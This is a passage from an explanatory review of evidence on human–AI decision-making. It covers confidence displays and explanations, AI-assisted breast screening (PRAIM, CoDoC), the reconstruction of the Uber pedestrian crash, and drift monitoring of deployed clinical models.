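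Steyvers and colleagues next selected the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because most lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overrode it, their answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the answers they rejected. As in the income experiment, people could better judge when to doubt the model but didn't know what to answer instead. People who could look up the answers might have benefited more.

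A model that hedges everything doesn't help either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes earlier work in which hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving their accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are old by 2026 standards, so the accuracy figures may not apply to current models. The effect of length depends more on readers, so there is less reason to think it has disappeared.

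### Averages over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

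People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment on classifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, the AI also scored 73% but people scored 55%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

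Neither explanations nor displays of confidence significantly changed how well combinations of people and AI performed. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because experiments with explanations may differ from those without them in many other ways. The results also varied so widely that explanations could help in some tasks and harm in others, even though the average effect was near zero.

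Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found a possible example. In experiments where people saw explanations and were told the right answer after each case, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30, though the range of plausible values included zero). Where people saw explanations but were never told the right answers, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Perhaps people need to see explanations turn out wrong a few times before they can judge new ones.

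However, only 24 of the results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the experiments assigned feedback at random. Feedback is also not enough by itself. Bansal and colleagues told people after every review whether they had been right, but explanations still gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence score. In hospitals, such feedback may take months or never arrive.

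### Easy tasks, lay participants and poor explanations

Many of these null results could come from easy tasks, lay participants or poor explanations. Easy tasks do not seem to be the main reason, because explanations also failed to help in the experiment with 100 people, where those who worked alone solved only 25% of the visual puzzles. Poor explanations are a more plausible reason, since the language model's arguments helped much more on the LSAT than the experts' two sentences did. Bansal and colleagues' participants also said they wanted better explanations, though hand-picked highlights did not make them more accurate.

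Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between lay participants and other types of participant. Many studies that focus on professionals are small or measure something other than decisions. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Their trust averaged 8.8 for an AI with explanations, 7.3 for one without, and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. It is a little worrying that they trusted the AI with explanations more than themselves, and the ratings cannot show whether that trust was deserved. The medical experts who tried egRUE, Wang and colleagues' method, often agreed with wrong predictions despite seeing the uncertainty scores.

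Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, studied hospital staff doing a realistic version of their own work. They used input from shift planners to design software that forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent, and suggested changes to the shift plan. Then they had 16 ward managers and nurses try several versions of it.

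In some versions, a shaded band around the forecast showed its uncertainty and was wider on less certain days. Participants averaged at least 0.94 out of 1 when finding the days that needed action, but scored only 0.28 to 0.50 when finding the most or least certain days. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even though the software included a note on how to read it. Adding the bands lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. Nine participants wanted more explanation of the forecasts, and one asked why absences were easier to predict on some days than on others.

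The software gave reasons for its suggested changes, typically that a change would reduce overstaffing, but didn't explain its uncertainty. Most participants who engaged with these explanations liked them, but they accepted an average of 4.5 out of six suggestions with explanations and 4.4 without. Eye tracking showed that they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the shift plan when explanations were present. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations partly replaced checking, though some shift in attention is unavoidable when the software adds text to read.

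Designing software with its users in this way can show whether professionals understand a display and what they find missing, before a hospital depends on it, but not whether the display leads to better schedules. The researchers drew the uncertainty bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the bands contained no information about the forecast's real errors. They also counted how many suggestions people accepted, but did not score whether each suggestion deserved to be accepted. The fall in confidence could therefore be a fault or an appropriate response to an uncertain forecast.

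## Evidence from systems in use

In a very large study of breast-cancer screening in Germany, software gave advice only when its confidence was high. Radiologists chose whether to use the software, as they do in a working clinic. Their choices complicated the study, because in an experiment a researcher decides who sees a confidence score.

### Breast-cancer screening in Germany

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and may recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

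The software applies selective prediction in two ways. One model, tuned to miss few cancers, tags the least suspicious cases as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Another, tuned to raise few false alarms, identifies highly suspicious cases. If the radiologist has judged such a case to be clear, the software shows an alert, marks the suspicious region and prompts a second look. The software tagged 57% of cases as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. It gave no advice on the remaining 42% or so.

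The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist filed the report using the software. The other 201,079 women formed the control group.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software (95% confidence interval: 5.7% to 30.8%), and the adjusted recall rate was about the same.

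The adjustment was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing which software to use. Some read the normal cases with the AI software and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because the AI software could not at first zoom in on all four images at once. The AI group therefore contained more easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues call this a severe selection bias, and they had to change their analysis plan because of it. The new analysis accounted for the tag and for which radiologists had read the case, and it gave most weight to cases that could easily have ended up in either group.

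The study's unadjusted counts show what each part of the adjustment does.

| Software's assessment | Cancers per 1,000, AI group | Cancers per 1,000, control | Recalls per 1,000, AI group | Recalls per 1,000, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13 | 0.23 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Not normal | 15.7 | 12.5 | 91.6 | 69.9 |

Among women whose cases the software did not tag as normal, clearly more cancers were found in the AI group, so the higher detection rate does not depend on elaborate statistics. The recall result does, because recalls were more common in the AI group in both rows and the difference disappears only after adjusting for which radiologists read the cases. The adjustment is sensible, and a check for remaining bias found almost none, but a randomised trial would not need it. Eisemann and colleagues cite one such trial, MASAI, in which AI support raised detection by 20% but also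 raised recalls from 2.0% to 2.2%.

The table also shows that the software's confidence was informative. Radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 5,800 women with a "normal" tag and 1 in 70 of the others. These figures leave out cancers that everyone missed, which only two to three years of follow-up will reveal. Follow-up should also show how much the extra detection helps patients. More than half of the adjusted increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early, non-invasive form that might never have harmed some of these women.

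### What the alerts contributed

In the AI group, the software flagged 3,959 cases as highly suspicious. Radiologists had judged 2,233 of these clear, which triggered an alert. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also pointed to cancer.

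The mark on the image is a simple explanation, since it shows which region triggered the alert. It probably helped, because a radiologist who has just missed a tumour could easily miss it again without being shown where to look. But no group saw the alert without the mark, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the explanation and how much from the prompt to look again. The software did not explain its "normal" tags or its uncertainty about the cases in the middle. PRAIM is therefore evidence that acting on the software's confidence can help, but not that explaining its uncertainty does.

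Vara sells the software and ran the study with the University of Lübeck. Its simpler account of the results, *PRAIM*, states that AI improved detection by 17.6% without increasing false positives. Both claims are based on the adjusted figures.

The paper also gives a hypothetical 57% reduction in reading work, which assumes that nobody reads the cases tagged as normal. In the study, radiologists still read all of these cases, spending a median of 16 seconds on them, compared with 30 seconds on cases without advice. Easy cases may take less time anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group.

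### Replays of past records

While PRAIM used fixed thresholds, CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns when a clinician is likely to do better than the model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, train it on the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome for each past case. Suppose that among past scans with scores near 0.3, the model was right 80% of the time and radiologists 90%. CoDoC would refer new scans with such scores to a radiologist. If the model was right 97% of the time near 0.95 and radiologists 92%, CoDoC would accept the model's answer there. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few unusual cases do not determine the rule.

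Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women from British breast screening. Two radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, had caught 67.6% of cancers and cleared 96.1% of healthy women. When CoDoC referred uncertain cases to the same process, these figures rose to 68.3% and 96.9%, and the average number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. False positives fell from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, a reduction of about a fifth, although the paper's abstract reports 25%.

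CoDoC also helped when the researchers moved a breast-cancer model to a new population in the United States, where the model performed worse. Compared with a single radiologist, CoDoC could reduce recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000 women while finding as many cancers. It needed local cases with known outcomes to learn the new rule, so this approach would not handle a shift that nobody had noticed.

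Referral did not always help. On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial models but not the two most accurate. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the referral rule to the test cases themselves, it barely improved on those two. If radiologists are no better than the model at any level of the model's confidence, no rule based on that confidence can improve on the model alone. The laboratory studies of reliance found the same problem when users rightly doubted a model but had no better answer.

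None of this took place in a clinic, and Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the work "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*. A replay assumes that radiologists would give the same opinions if they received only the cases that were hard for the model, perhaps knowing why they had received them. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected half of the alerts and switched programs halfway through their worklists, which a replay could not have predicted. So far, the British records have an advantage over PRAIM because they include 39 months of follow-up and therefore count many cancers that the radiologists missed at screening.

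CoDoC gives no explanation either. It receives a score and returns a decision to accept or refer, so any benefit in these replays comes from the score and the record of past errors.

### A label that kept changing

In the 2018 Arizona crash described earlier, an Uber test car's software kept changing its label for a woman pushing a bicycle across the road and did not brake in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did.

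| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
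| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from how objects with the same label usually behave. Whenever the woman's label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was crossing the road.

A consistent label might not have saved her, because while the software labeled her a "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along the lane like other traffic.

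The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a full second without alerting the operator. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The software was also designed not to brake at full strength if a collision was already unavoidable.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone, and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests to avoid radar interference.

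After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's own simulation, a later version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. That version also labelled the pedestrian correctly, so the simulation does not show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped on its own.

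The crash shows that a system can produce signs of uncertainty and have no rule for acting on them. It does not show that changing labels are a good alarm. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and if the labels of harmless objects often changed on those trips, a car that braked at every change might be unusable. The investigators' timeline also gives no confidence scores, so an ordinary uncertainty score could have been low each time the software assigned a new label.

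The record of labels and predicted paths explained the failure to developers, though only after the woman's death. It linked the failure to a specific design decision, which a heat map of her image could not have done, and Uber then reversed that decision.

### Alarms about deployed models

False alarms are also a problem for software that monitors deployed models for distribution shift. These monitors mostly compare recent inputs or outputs with older ones, because the true answers arrive late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that engineers rely on these comparisons even though they correlate only weakly with loss of performance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), which uses explanations to detect shift, warns that comparing inputs alone can lead to needless retraining.

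A drift alarm can be false because the data have not changed, or because they have changed in a way that does not affect the model's accuracy. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured the first kind by simulating 30 days of monitoring on census data with no shift. The population stability index, a common industry measure, sorts each feature's values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin with the original data. With 50 cases a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days, because each bin held only about five cases and the shares varied widely by chance. With 150 cases a day, it raised an alarm on about 12 days, and with 250 or more it almost never did.

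Other tests rarely raised false alarms, but some also missed real changes. One, maximum mean discrepancy, detected almost none of the shifts in people's ages that Singh introduced. Depending on the test, a small hospital that reads 50 scans a day could therefore have a monitor that warns constantly or hardly ever.

The second kind of false alarm is harder to count because it requires checking whether accuracy really fell. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, checked this using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The monitor applied maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs, and this worked much better than in Singh's simulation.

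The monitor detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, but none when two hospitals upgraded a blood test for heart damage. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two other blood tests. The model was generally less accurate when the monitor detected a shift. After the changes in test ordering, for example, its AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. Retraining the model when the monitor detected a shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

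This is good evidence that a monitor can find harmful shifts without labels. But the study was again a replay, and many of its tests used changes the researchers had picked in advance as potentially harmful. The results therefore do not show what share of alarms in routine use would precede a real loss.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, came closer to routine use by installing a monitor at two large British hospital trusts. It tracked two commercial products for reading chest X-rays, using old scans rather than those of current patients. At least one author worked for the company that makes the monitoring platform. The monitor found few changes in the products' outputs, but the results cover only one trust because the other's data had passed a 30-day deletion limit before the researchers extracted them.

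The study set each chart's limits to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm over the study period. Each possible finding, such as fluid around the lung, had one chart for too many positive results and one for too few. A product with ten findings would need 20 charts and would raise about one false alarm on average over that period, even if nothing changed. The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy, so it cannot show whether any alarm was right.

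At one trust, readers also agreed with the products more often as the weeks passed. Luis and colleagues suggest that the readers were becoming over-reliant on the products. The readers could equally have learned when the products were right, and distinguishing between these explanations would require the true diagnoses.

Newer methods aim to raise alarms only for changes that harm a model's performance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that causes an excessive loss of performance, and sets a mathematical limit on the rate of false alarms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor designed to ignore shifts that leave performance intact. Such guarantees are not evidence of how the alarms perform in working hospitals.

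Good data on AI systems in use are scarce partly because many hospitals do little monitoring. According to Stanford HAI, a research institute, many AI systems in radiology have only limited monitoring, although radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI-enabled medical devices authorised by the US regulator by December 2025. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), an interview study, suggests in its title that it is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring.

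Checking a sample of cases against the true diagnosis avoids the problem of harmless shifts, but it takes time. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review, raises the question of how many patients a model must misclassify before anyone can detect a drop in performance. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 8%, a hospital needs about 380 checked cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. The model will have made about 30 errors in those cases alone, compared with 19 at the old rate.

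That delay matters less when performance declines slowly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of 1.83 million hospital records from Maryland, where models predicting deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year and then gradually got worse. Regular checks would probably catch a decline like that. A new scanner can cause a sudden drop, and in that case an alarm based on unlabelled data is most useful as a prompt to check some cases straight away.
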